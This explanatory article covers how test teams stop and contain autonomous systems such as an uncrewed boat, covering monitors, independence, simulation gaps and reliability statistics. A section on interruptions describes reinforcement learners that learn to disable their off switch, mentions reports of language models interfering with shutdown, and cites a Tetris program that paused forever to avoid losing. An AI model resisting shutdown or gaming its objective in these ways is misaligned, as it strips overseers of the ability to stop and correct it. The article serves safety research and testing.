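# Stopping and containing autonomous systems during testing

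## What is tested, who can intervene, and what containment means

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without anyone steering it from moment to moment. Examples include self-driving cars, uncrewed aircraft and boats, warehouse robots, and software agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf. Engineers test these systems before putting them to use, when some of their behaviour is still unknown. The people running the test therefore need a way to stop the system, or at least to keep it from harming people and property, if it does something they did not foresee. Containment means keeping a system's effects within limits that the team set in advance.

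Missile ranges had officers who could destroy a rocket in flight decades before anyone trained a neural network to steer a car. Learned software is harder to stop and contain because no programmer wrote the rules it follows.

### Autonomy, AI and learned controllers

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for military test teams, defines autonomy as a machine performing a task that people have delegated to it, without outside control. AI is one means of performing the task. In the manual's example, a ground vehicle delivers cargo. Software trained on data might interpret the camera images, while the route planner might follow rules that programmers wrote by hand. The vehicle would still count as autonomous if programmers had written all of its software this way. Its autonomy also varies along the route. It drives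 alone on clear roads, pulls over when it detects a construction crew, waits for a remote operator to guide it past, and then continues alone.

For this sort of reason, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, apply the word "autonomous" to tasks rather than whole machines. They distinguish decisions about goals, about what the present situation is, and about what to do next. By "decision" they mean only a selection among alternatives, which doesn't imply awareness. A mine-clearing robot might choose its own path and judge which objects are mines, but have to let a person decide whether to remove one. Even a pressure landmine meets their definition, since it discriminates between targets and everything else. It doesn't need new test methods, though, because people already understand what sets it off. In general, testers have to measure fewer things directly when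 they better understand what drives a system's choices.

A learned controller takes much of that understanding away. It is software that chooses actions by rules acquired through training, which adjusts a large set of numbers until the output scores better on some measure. In supervised learning, the measure comes from examples. A developer might collect camera images from many harbour trips, pair each with the rudder angle that a skipper chose, and adjust the program until its answers are close to the skipper's. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions and receives rewards, and training adjusts it to favour actions that lead to the highest total reward over a run. Developers often do this in simulation, where hitting a pier only lowers the program's score.

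After training, the developer can freeze the controller so that it enters the field with the rules it has learned. If the developer uses online learning instead, the controller keeps learning while the system operates, so its behaviour can change partway through a test.

### How a test differs from operation

By the time a system is in operation, its owners should have evidence that it can do its job under the conditions they expect. Developmental testing happens earlier, while engineers are still changing the design, and its purpose is to learn how the system performs. According to the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook, testers want to know when the system performs well, when it is ineffective or unsafe, and where its performance remains uncertain. They can resolve some of that uncertainty only by running the system under the conditions in question.

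This would be less of a worry with a trained driver or pilot on board, who provides a layer of protection separate from the machine. Autonomy removes that layer, and responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, developer and tester. The department also warns that autonomous systems may often have to be tested before anyone understands all the risks.

Porter and colleagues consider unexpected behaviour almost inevitable in systems of this kind. They do not regard it as bad in itself, since one hope for AI is that it will find workable solutions that people missed. So "unexpected behaviour" means behaviour that the test team did not predict, whether or not any part has failed. A boat that swerves may have a faulty sensor, or it may be avoiding a log that nobody on shore can see.

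Intervention complicates testing because it changes what the test measures. Porter and colleagues point out that when a person steps in, the run doesn't show how the system would have managed alone. A test team also needs runs without a person to learn that, although those runs can't show whether someone could have stepped in successfully. The problem hardly arises in ordinary service, where an operator who prevents a collision by stepping in has done the right thing, whatever the machine would have done next.

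### The people and the equipment

Job titles vary between organisations, but the roles are fairly stable. The test director runs the trial and decides whether each run goes ahead. An operator has authority to command the system, including to stop it. A safety supervisor watches the system and intervenes when necessary; in a car this is the safety driver, and in an aircraft the safety pilot. The range safety officer looks after the test area and the people around it, and can call a halt even when the director wants to continue. On a small trial one person may hold several of these roles, but a safety supervisor who is also taking notes cannot watch the system continuously.

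One party can have authority over an autonomous system while another controls it. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) has separate terms for the human in command and for the person or software exercising control at a given moment. Software can exercise control under authority from a human commander, who can withdraw that authority at any time. For tests on weapons ranges, the department suggests that designers consider giving several operators the ability to cease fire.

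Engineers also describe human oversight by a person's place in "the loop". A human *in* the loop must approve an action before it happens. A human *on* the loop watches and intervenes when something looks wrong. A system with the human *out of* the loop runs without oversight. The same machine can operate in all three ways in one afternoon. During a test, a safety supervisor serves as the human on the loop, even if the finished product will run without one.

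The system under test is the autonomous system whose behaviour the trial is meant to reveal. The command link is the radio or network connection through which the operator reaches it. A monitor is a device or program that watches the system and can intervene when it comes near a limit. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook describes a deterministic "wrapper" around the software under test, with authority to bring the system into a fail-safe condition. Deterministic means that the wrapper always responds to the same input in the same way. Early in a project such a monitor may not exist, in which case Porter and colleagues would let a human supervisor do its work, but only for tasks that a person can meaningfully oversee.

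The termination device permanently ends the system's motion or operation. It might be a fuel shutoff valve on a boat or an explosive charge on a rocket. It works best with its own receiver and power supply, so that a fault in the controller doesn't disable it.

### Hazard, mishap and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazards, mishaps and risk, which everyday speech mixes. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a boat under power near an occupied pier. A mishap is the harmful event. In its 2021 guide, the Department of Defense counts unintended death, injury and work-related illness as mishaps, along with damage to property, equipment or the environment, so losing the test boat would also be a mishap. Risk combines the severity and probability of a mishap.

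The department uses "causal factor" to mean whatever turns a hazard into a mishap, such as a software error, a failed sensor or a gust of wind. Containment can lower risk without changing the causal factor. If the team clears the pier, a collision injures nobody, and if the team can cut the engine in time, a collision becomes less likely, whatever made the boat turn. Containment can therefore work against behaviour that nobody predicted, whereas a repair needs a known fault.

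### A boat turns towards a pier

Suppose a team is testing an uncrewed boat, steered by a learned controller, that is meant to cross a harbour basin to a buoy. Partway across, 100 metres from a pier, the boat turns and heads straight for the pier at 5 metres per second. The team has 20 seconds before the boat hits. The operator's screen shows no fault, and nobody knows why the boat turned.

The simplest response is a **stop**, in which the safety supervisor presses a button and the engine goes into neutral. This ends only powered motion, so the boat coasts and then drifts with wind and current, possibly still towards the pier. If it coasts for 30 metres, the command must take effect within the first 14 seconds, which includes the time the supervisor needs to notice the turn and believe it.

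In a **takeover**, control passes from the system under test to a person or a backup controller, which is a simpler program that engineers have already verified. Here the operator takes the helm by remote control and steers round the pier with the engine still running. The team can later hand control back to the system and continue the run. This depends on a working link, a rudder that responds, and an operator who can tell which way the boat is pointing. The Department of Defense recommends in the 2021 guide that operators have this ability "as appropriate and feasible", and acknowledges that in some situations they will not have it.

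An **abort** ends the task. The operator cancels the crossing, and the boat moves to a safe state, meaning one in which it poses acceptable risk given where it is and what it is doing. The team might have chosen a slow circle in open water. Nobody has to steer, which helps if the operator is far away or looking after several boats. But software on board has to bring the boat to that open water, and if the learned controller does it, the abort relies on the same program that has just turned the boat towards the pier. The department's guide therefore recommends keeping the operator's override separate from the AI software, perhaps with its own command pathway.

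A safe state can also turn out badly. One of the department's examples is an uncrewed sea-craft whose steering cable snapped. The craft detected the failure and went into its preset safe state, which made it spin until it ran out of fuel. A remote operator could hardly have steered it any better with a broken cable. The guide suggests a remote shut-off switch instead.

**Termination** goes further than an abort. The team triggers the termination device, the fuel valve closes, and nobody can reopen it from shore. The boat may run aground or sink, and the team accepts that loss to end the danger from its engine. Usage varies, and the department's precept on aborting a mission also covers disabling the system and self-destruction. The distinction is still useful because the team can try the crossing again after an abort but may have lost the boat after a termination.

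**Containment** includes all of these, as well as measures already in place before the boat turned, which work even if nobody notices a problem. For example, the team might have cleared the pier, strung a floating barrier in front of it, capped the boat's speed and put only half an hour's fuel in the tank.

Containment should be independent, meaning that whatever makes the system misbehave must not also disable its containment. This matters most when the command link fails, which engineers call a lost link. The department's guide gives the example of a ground vehicle that keeps rolling down a slope after losing communications. On the boat, a lost link disables every command the shore party sends over it, whether to stop, take over or abort. It also disables termination if that signal uses the same radio. The barrier still works, and so does an on-board monitor that measures the boat's position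 independently.

The barrier also helps the team learn more from a run. A supervisor who presses the button at 90 metres never finds out whether the boat would have turned away by itself at 60. With an empty pier and a barrier in front of it, the supervisor can risk waiting longer. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense similarly credits monitors with permitting more aggressive exploratory testing.

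The team had to choose its safeguards at the dock, without knowing that the boat would turn or why, because nobody can fit a fuel valve or string a barrier in 20 seconds. Every team that tests an autonomous system must likewise choose its safeguards before it knows what might go wrong. What must be in place before anyone switches on a system that may behave in ways its testers don't expect?

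## Why the behaviour of a learned system cannot be settled before the test

The harbour team would need few safeguards if it could work out at the dock everything the boat might do. Engineers can inspect the software, run it in simulation, collect hours of trouble-free operation or attempt a mathematical proof. These methods all reduce the uncertainty, but with a learned controller they leave enough that the team still has to run the real boat to find out the rest.

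### Four sources of unexpected behaviour

A failed part may have caused the boat to turn towards the pier. If the compass sticks, for example, the controller steers by a false heading. Engineers can measure on a bench how often compasses stick, and a second compass on board would reveal that one of them was wrong.

A programmer may instead have made a coding error, such as passing an angle in degrees to a routine that takes radians. Every copy of the software contains the same mistake, even though no part has worn out. A reviewer has a good chance of finding the mistake by comparing the code with its specification, the document that sets out what the code should do.

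The boat could also turn because its training objective rewarded the wrong thing. If the developers deducted points for every second of the crossing but hardly any for scraping a pier, training would favour a quick route that scrapes the pier. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) cites a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever so that it never lost. The program was working correctly, since pausing was the best move under its objective.

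The last possibility is an input unlike those in training. If the developers collected all their images in summer, they have none of low winter sun on wet concrete, and the controller might respond to the glare as it would to open water. In its 2025 guidebook, the US Department of Defense describes a vision component that triggers a stop whenever the camera detects a certain shade of red, whatever the object's shape. If that shade appeared only on stop signs in the training images, the component would have been right every time in training, but it would also stop the car for a barn of the same red.

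An engineer can find and repair a stuck compass or a wrong unit. But a system with a poor objective or an unfamiliar input can fail even when every part works and every line of code does what its programmer intended, so the operator's screen shows no fault. The Department of Defense notes in its 2021 precepts guide that a learned function may not have a specification to check it against. Testing can miss the problem because testers often share the developers' assumptions. A team that didn't think of winter sun when it collected images probably won't schedule a winter test.

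The department suggests setting confidence boundaries for a learned model and passing the decision to a person whenever a prediction falls outside them. That helps if the model's confidence drops when its input is strange. But neural networks can give confident answers to images unlike anything in their training data.

### A deterministic controller can still surprise

A frozen learned controller can be deterministic and still be hard to predict. Given the same stored image twice, it returns the same rudder angle twice. But to predict its behaviour in the harbour, an engineer would have to know which images the camera will deliver and how the controller responds to each. A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10^24,082 different forms. Engineers cannot test them all, and a learned controller has no short list of rules from which they could work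 out its response to the rest.

Testers can group the images into conditions such as light, wind and traffic, but there are still too many combinations to test. The Department of Defense estimates that the combinations of weather, terrain, background clutter, other vehicles and adversaries could easily run to billions or trillions. Twelve factors with ten settings each make a trillion combinations, which would take about 1.9 million years to test at one a minute.

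Engineers can test many machines at a few points and use a physical law to predict how they will behave in between. If a bridge holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, it will hold 15. The department warns that learned components may have no such physical model. A boat steered by a learned component might cross safely in 10 knots of wind and in 20, but turn the wrong way in 15.

Small differences can also grow during a run. A ripple changes the image slightly, so the controller steers a degree further left. The boat is now in a different place, so the next image differs more. Two crossings that began from the same mark can end far apart, even though the controller is deterministic.

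Some software is also nondeterministic, meaning it can give different answers when the same scenario is run again, so one successful run doesn't settle how it will behave even in the scenario the team tested. Testers have to repeat the scenario often enough to catch the unlikely outcomes, and the department concedes that the effort may become prohibitive as the number of possible outcomes grows.

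### From simulation to hardware

Simulation is the obvious place to first test a learned controller, and often where it was trained. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports that most current control systems for two-legged robots are trained in simulation and then transferred to hardware. The survey rates this as the most practical approach, although the transfer takes considerable effort. Engineers call the loss of performance between simulation and hardware the sim-to-real gap.

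An agent that performs well in simulation can fail almost completely in the real world. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) describes a low-cost benchmark that runs the same reinforcement-learning task in both. The researchers trained an agent in simulation and then evaluated it in three settings: the simulation itself, a system with real-world input, and a full real-world system. On a normalised scale, the agent scored between about 11.3 and 12.0 in simulation and below 0.03 in the other two settings. The agent was the same throughout, so its high score in simulation did not predict its performance elsewhere. This result comes from one agent on one platform, and other controllers transfer much better.

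*Quantifying and Visualizing Sim-to-Real Gaps* (Kawachi, 2025) compares two ways of training a controller for the same two-wheeled balancing robot. The robot's motor turns 110 times for each turn of the wheel, and such high gear ratios are a known difficulty for controllers trained in simulation. One controller was trained with domain randomisation, a common technique in which developers vary the simulated physics in the hope that reality will fall within the range. This controller oscillated persistently. For the other, Kawachi first measured how strongly the real robot responded to changes in position, speed, tilt and rate of tilt, then penalised the controller during training for departing from those values. On hardware, this second controller steadied the robot in about the time predicted in simulation.

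So the gap can be narrowed, at least on this robot. But the better method required experiments on the physical machine before a good controller existed.

Simulation can also mislead a team that only wants to compare controllers. *DexCtrl* (2025) describes a controller for a robot hand that rotates objects between its fingers. The researchers tested it and several alternatives on twelve real objects that had not appeared in training, with ten random starting poses per object and no further training on the hardware. Their controller ranked well, but the differences between controllers were larger on the real hand than in simulation. A team that looked only at the simulated results would have underestimated how badly the weaker controllers would do.

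### How much a clean record proves

If simulation can't establish how the boat will behave, the team might run the real boat until it has a long record without failures. They would need to determine how long that record has to be.

Suppose each crossing fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* crossings without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The team wants to know how large *p* could be before such a record becomes implausible, which statisticians commonly take to mean a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* crossings with no failures.

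Sixty crossings without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 3/60, or one crossing in 20.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show that a system fails less than once per million hours, a team needs about three million hours without a failure. That is 342 years for one machine running day and night, or about three and a half years for a hundred machines. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours, provided the team does not change the software after the failure.

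The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions in which people will use the system. Sixty crossings on one calm afternoon are closer to one trial repeated sixty times, and the team can learn very little from them about how the system will behave in fog.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, makes the classic argument that testing of this sort cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. A common requirement for flight-critical equipment on airliners is a failure probability of at most one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that equipment meets this requirement takes three billion flights without a failure, or 30 billion hours, which would take a single aircraft about 3.4 million years.

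Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to reduce the amount of testing needed. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the rate at which engineers find and fix errors, but they still required excessive testing. Fault-tolerant software runs several versions written by separate programmers, so that one version can fail without bringing down the aircraft. If two versions each fail on one flight in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both should fail together on only one flight in 10 billion. But the failures may not be independent, because two programmers may misread the same sentence in the specification. Confirming by test that joint failures are that rare would take billions of flights, which is the testing the second version was meant to avoid.

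Later researchers in software reliability have not found a way round these numbers. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, yet its drafters recognise that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

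Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. This would have taken the fleets of the time tens to hundreds of years. The lower end follows from the death rate of American drivers, which is roughly one per 100 million miles. A fleet needs about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. Showing that it is slightly better takes far more miles, because the fleet must record enough deaths to separate two similar rates. Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self Driving Cars* quotes Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions. By the 3/*n* rule, 10 million miles without a death is compatible with a death rate thirty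 times that of human drivers.

A test can be shorter if it counts something more common than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes. He reasoned that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, which will keep most crashes from killing anyone. Using RAND's graph, he estimated that the test would require about one million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. This is a good way to measure crash rates, but using it to infer death rates requires assuming that a learned driver crashes in much the same ways as a person. If it has fewer scrapes in car parks but fails to brake for pedestrians at night, its crash rate could fall while its death rate rises.

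### Simulation, staged scenarios and proof

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers needed new test methods, and that regulation should adapt as the technology changed. The engineering news site GlobalSpec, reporting on their work, listed simulators, mathematical modelling, scenario testing and pilot studies among the candidates. These methods provide evidence that ordinary driving cannot, but each depends on an assumption that developers can check only on the real system.

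Simulation removes the shortage of test hours. The Department of Defense describes simulations that run faster than real time and can examine a system over trillions of scenarios. A boat could complete three million simulated hours without a failure, and the 3/*n* rule would then apply to the simulated harbour. What the result implies about the real harbour depends on the sim-to-real gap. The department acknowledges that methods covering many circumstances rely on simplifications that make them less accurate, while the most accurate tests are slow, expensive and few. It therefore recommends alternating between the two. Engineers learn that the simulated results disagree with reality only by operating the real system. The usual cause is a flaw in the simulation, which they repair before running the large batch again.

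Scenario sampling makes better use of real runs. Suppose the danger is a ferry crossing the boat's path in strong glare, which happens on one crossing in 1,000. By staging it every time, the team can collect as many encounters in 300 runs as in 300,000 ordinary crossings. If all 300 go well, the failure rate in that scenario is below about 1%, and the scenario adds less than one failure per 100,000 crossings to the total. The method relies on the figure of one in 1,000 being right and on somebody having thought of ferries and glare. Automated searches can look for combinations that cause trouble, but only among the variables someone has put into the simulator.

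Formal verification tries to replace sampling with proof. Engineers describe the system mathematically and show that no state in the description leads to an unsafe result. The proof covers every case, including those nobody thought of testing. However, Johnson and Butler caution in *Design for Validation* that this is feasible only for a system designed with proof in mind. A large network with millions of parameters set by training is a poor candidate, which is one reason engineers prefer to verify a simple monitor and use it to check the learned controller.

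A proof also applies to the mathematical description, which may differ from the machine. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, train a neural network on a finite set of data points to estimate how far a mathematical model departs from a detailed simulator. They then give a formal guarantee for all states, including those without data. A designer can allow for this estimated gap when building the controller. They demonstrated the method on a small wheeled robot and a pendulum. The guarantee covers only the gap between the model and the simulator, so someone still has to compare the simulator with the real robot.

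### Retraining and learning during operation

All of this evidence concerns one version of the controller. When a programmer corrects a line in handwritten software, colleagues can see which line changed and trace what depends on it. Retraining may alter every number in the network. A developer who adds winter images to fix the glare problem could also change how the boat responds to kayaks in July, and nothing in the new network would show this. The Department of Defense therefore treats a system's validation as void if the system learns afterward.

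Under the 3/*n* rule, *n* goes back to zero for the new controller. The old controller's sixty good crossings may still suggest which conditions to test next, but the team cannot add them to the new controller's record. Frequent retraining therefore limits how low a failure rate a developer can demonstrate. Suppose a developer runs 100 boats around the clock and retrains every month. Each version collects at most 72,000 hours, so the developer can't demonstrate anything better than one failure per 24,000 hours, however many years the programme lasts.

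A frozen controller at least stays the same between retrainings. During a run, the boat can record new data and work out new rules, which it stores for engineers to study, as long as it keeps acting on the rules it had at launch.

When a system keeps learning during operation, test results give only what the Department of Defense calls a snapshot of its behaviour. In the department's example, a ground vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. This change might be barely noticeable on green terrain but make the vehicle useless on a dirt road. A controller can also drift away from the performance its owners need, or lose nearly all of its original training as new experience replaces it, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Responses to rare emergencies are the most likely to be lost, since everyday operation gives no practice in them.

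Online learning also complicates testing a hundred machines at once to collect hours quickly, because their hours can be added together only if the machines are copies. Once each machine learns from its own experience, their behaviour diverges, and one machine's test record without failures no longer counts towards the others.

The department does not yet regard online learning as widespread, but it sees a military advantage in machines that adapt to an enemy, since a system that always responds in the same way is easier to outwit. Its 2021 guide therefore sets conditions for learning instead of prohibiting it. Operational safety precept OSP-11 recommends that the operator be able to disable learning mode. The guide warns that switching the mode back on introduces risk, because the system's behaviour may then change in unknown ways. For the switch to work, designers have to isolate the learning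 function so that turning it off leaves the validated behaviour intact.

Under design safety precept DSP-13, newly learned behaviour should not affect safety functions until engineers have validated it. The system may store what it learns in the meantime. For instance, an uncrewed aircraft might learn a new profile of temperature and air density from routine flights, and engineers would assess it before the aircraft used it for anything related to safety.

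Precept DSP-13 is meant to keep unvalidated behaviour away from safety functions from the start, while OSP-11 lets a person halt the learning when something looks odd. Halting the learning does not restore the earlier controller, so a test team would also want a saved copy to reload.

Despite these precepts, the guide allows commanders to leave learning on during a mission if the likely benefit justifies acting on unvalidated rules. That may be reasonable in combat, but it is harder to defend in a test, because the team would be collecting evidence about a controller that keeps changing.

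### When interruptions become part of training

Containment can change what a system learns. Each time a safety supervisor stops a run, the stop may become part of the data the controller learns from, either immediately or at the next retraining.

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so it earns a larger reward. In this version, an outdoor run earns 10 and an indoor run earns 6, which keeps the proportions of their example. It rains half the time, without warning. When rain catches the robot outside, a person shuts it down and carries it in, and the run earns 0.

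A learner that averages over all its outdoor runs values them at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Since indoor work is worth 6, it stays indoors, even on days that would have stayed dry. The person only wanted to keep the robot out of the rain, but the shutdowns also made it prefer indoor work. This happens whenever interruptions spoil more than 40% of outdoor runs. A learner that estimates the value of an *uninterrupted* run still arrives at 10 and keeps going outside.

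Averaging has a more worrying consequence if the robot can reach its own off switch. Suppose disabling the switch takes a little time and reduces the reward by one point. Outdoor runs are then worth 9, so training favours disabling it. The rewards alone produce this result, even if the robot has no fear of being switched off. Researchers have also reported experiments in which language models interfered with attempts to shut them down.

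The robot's learning algorithm determines which kind of learner it is. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table of estimated values for each action in each situation. After every step, they update one entry using the reward just received plus an estimate of what comes next. Q-learning bases that estimate on the best action available in the new situation, even if the robot did something else, while Sarsa bases it on the action that actually followed. So when a person forces a shutdown outside, Q-learning still credits the trip with the value of carrying a box, whereas Sarsa credits it with the value of the shutdown.

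Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is "safely interruptible", meaning that it eventually learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again. Sarsa lacks this property, but a small change is enough to provide it. The modified version, Safe Sarsa, makes its update with an action drawn from its own policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, instead of the action a person forced. They left open whether policy-search algorithms, which adjust the policy directly, could also be made safely interruptible.

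*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis. Evolution strategies, a form of policy search, try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward. Interruptions lower that total, so these methods learn to avoid them. The paper also corrected the popular explanation that algorithms ignore interruptions because they are "off-policy", meaning they can learn about a policy other than the one they follow. Safe Sarsa ignores interruptions even though it learns about the policy it follows.

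The algorithms were tested in two small grid worlds, with 15 training runs each. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled an off switch. In the other, the agent could get a small reward by drinking whisky, which then made many of its moves random and the goal harder to reach.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
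| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Safe Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignore any outside change to their actions, including damage they should avoid. Safe Sarsa was also less dependable than it appears in the table, because individual runs sometimes fluctuated between leaving the switch alone and disabling it.

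The proofs require the robot to keep exploring, so early in training the stop button must sometimes fail. Under one schedule that satisfies Orseau and Armstrong's proof, the robot would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps. Other settings reduce that share but slow exploration. Such failures may be tolerable in simulation, but no safety supervisor would accept them beside a real machine. The proofs also assume a finite table of situations that the robot visits repeatedly, which does not describe a neural network steering by camera.

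Freezing the controller during a test avoids the problem for that run, but the team may want to retrain on the data later. A shutdown leaves Q-learning's estimates unaffected only if the log records the action that the person forced. If the log records instead that the robot chose to carry a box and earned nothing, Q-learning counts the loss as a result of working outdoors and arrives at 5 after all. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted runs is likely to introduce a bias of its own. A boat trained only on crossings that nobody had to stop would have very few examples of what happens when it heads for a pier.

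## The argument for requiring containment, and what the rules demand

The harbour team has to launch the boat before it knows everything the boat might do. The case for having containment in place by then has five premises:

1. Testing begins before anyone knows all the hazards.
2. Inspection, simulation and earlier runs cannot rule out dangerous behaviour.
3. Autonomy removes the human operator, who used to provide a separate layer of protection.
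4. An accident may harm people who have no part in the test.
5. A containment layer can be much simpler than the system it contains, so engineers can verify it separately.

The conclusion is that a team should not switch the system on until they can stop it or confine its effects. Without the last premise, the other premises would be a reason not to test such systems at all.

### Unknown hazards and a missing operator

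A team that already knew every hazard would have little reason to run the test. The Department of Defense points out in its 2025 guidebook that proving a system safe requires proving that no hazards exist, which is far harder than proving that one does. An autonomous boat that has made many good crossings could still turn the wrong way on the next, and one wrong turn would be enough to prove that the hazard exists.

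Some developers wait for failures and repair each one before the next run. Engineers call this "fly-fix-fly", and the department lists it among the practices that make safety harder to achieve. It works well enough when a failure takes an afternoon to repair, but if the first failure could kill someone, the team has to limit the damage before it knows what needs repairing.

On a crewed boat, the skipper limits the damage when something goes wrong. If the bow swings towards the pier, the skipper takes the wheel without first working out whether the compass or the software is to blame. According to the Department of Defense, operators spend many years learning to avoid and limit risks, and building all that knowledge into a design is a massive undertaking. Even with highly trained crews, accidents with the department's systems kill several people and destroy millions of dollars' worth of equipment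 every year. An autonomous boat may one day do better, but during the test nobody knows whether this one does, and there is no skipper aboard to take over.

Under design safety precept DSP-10 in the Department of Defense's 2021 precepts guide, an uncrewed system should have redundant safeguards against failures that an operator would have prevented on a crewed one. Its means of failing safely and recovering should also be in proportion to its autonomy.

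### People outside the test

The test crew knows about the danger and can refuse to take part, but someone fishing from the pier has not agreed to the risk and may not even know about the test.

However, many tests take place with nobody nearby. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the US military adapt its test safety policies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, partly to make testing more efficient. It notes that a failure may still be costly, but that the risk to human life differs from that of a crewed system. A policy meant to protect a test pilot could be needlessly strict for an uncrewed aircraft over a desert.

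This is a good objection to giving every test the same safeguards. But the desert test still needs containment, because people stay safe only if the aircraft stays over the desert. A large closed area can provide that containment, as long as something keeps the aircraft inside it, such as a limited fuel load.

### Putting numbers on a simple layer

A rough calculation shows how much containment can achieve. Harm requires the system to behave dangerously, the containment to fail, and someone to be in the way. The expected harm per hour is therefore

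harm per hour = *d* × *f* × *e*

where *d* is the number of dangerous behaviours per hour, *f* is the chance that containment fails when one occurs, and *e* is the chance that someone is then exposed.

Suppose the boat makes a dangerous turn once in ten hours, the containment fails once in 100 such turns, and someone is on the pier 1% of the time. These figures are invented, but they give

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

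or one harmful accident in 100,000 hours. Without containment, *f* would be 1 and there would be an accident every 1,000 hours.

The calculation also makes the evidence easier to collect. To demonstrate a rate of one accident in 100,000 hours just by running the boat, the team would need 300,000 hours without an accident, or about 34 years. The team can check the three factors separately in much less time. If the boat makes a dangerous turn every ten hours, a few weeks of running will be enough to measure that rate. A camera can record how often the pier is occupied. To test the containment, the team can stage emergencies by steering the boat at a floating target and checking that the fuel valve closes. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 successes in a row put the failure rate below about 1%. At ten minutes per test, that takes 50 hours.

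This is feasible because the containment layer's task is simple. A device that measures the distance to the pier and closes a valve at 20 metres doesn't have to recognise kayaks, plan a route or determine why the boat turned. The 300 successes remain useful after the developers retrain the controller, as long as the containment equipment stays the same and the boat doesn't start approaching the pier in ways the team never staged. The Department of Defense describes monitors that work with any control algorithm, however complex, that meets their interface requirements.

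The department says that a monitor makes the whole system more complicated, uses computing power and needs verification of its own. The boundary between safe and unsafe can also be difficult to define. One distance may be enough for a boat near a pier, but for a car in traffic the boundary depends on its speed, the road surface and what other drivers are about to do. A monitor that has to account for all this could become nearly as complicated as the controller. The premise that containment can be simpler than the controller is therefore most convincing when a few measurements are enough to detect the danger.

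### Independence

The team has to set *f* to the chance that containment fails *when the boat is behaving dangerously*, which can be much higher than the chance that it fails in a staged test.

Suppose the learned controller and the monitor both get the boat's position from the same satellite receiver, and the receiver is wrong by 60 metres. The controller tries to steer for the middle of the basin but heads for the pier instead. The monitor uses the same wrong position, calculates that the pier is a safe distance away, and leaves the valve open.

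If this fault causes 19% of the dangerous turns, the monitor fails in all of those and in 1% of the rest, so *f* is 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.01, or about 0.2. The expected harm becomes

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0002

which is one accident in 5,000 hours, twenty times as many as before. The team's 300 staged emergencies would not have revealed this if the receiver was working properly in all of them.

Containment is independent of the system when its chance of failing is the same whether or not the system is misbehaving. Engineers call a fault that disables both a common-cause failure. A team can look for such faults by listing everything the controller and the containment share, including sensors, power supplies, processors and radio channels. Precept DSP-10 in the Department of Defense's 2021 guide recommends minimising common-cause failures that carry serious risks. DSP-9 recommends separating safety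 software from other software, physically and in function. In one of the department's examples, a ground vehicle runs its stability checks on a different processor from its navigation software.

A second satellite receiver of the same model would help if the first broke, but jamming could cause errors in both. A laser rangefinder pointed at the pier is better because it uses neither the satellite signal nor the same electronics.

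Butler and Finelli doubted that testing could confirm this kind of independence, but they were considering the extremely low failure rates of airliners. The harbour team only needs a failure rate of one in 100, which it can test. It can also deliberately give the controller a false position to see whether the monitor still works. It may still overlook a shared cause of failure.

Exposure can also depend on the boat's behaviour. A controller that has never encountered kayaks may be most likely to swerve when kayakers are around. Even if the pier and the water near it are empty 99% of the time, someone may be in the way during half the dangerous turns. In that case, *e* is 0.5 and the expected harm is fifty times the team's estimate.

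The US military standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, ranks ways of reducing risk from most to least effective: eliminating the hazard by design, altering the design to reduce the risk, adding safety devices, adding warnings, and using signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. A team following this order would first ask whether it has to test near a pier. Moving the test to open water removes that hazard even if no one knows why the boat might turn. A fuel valve is a safety device, so it ranks lower, but still above a warning light or a notice to stay off the pier.

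### Could simulation replace the risky tests?

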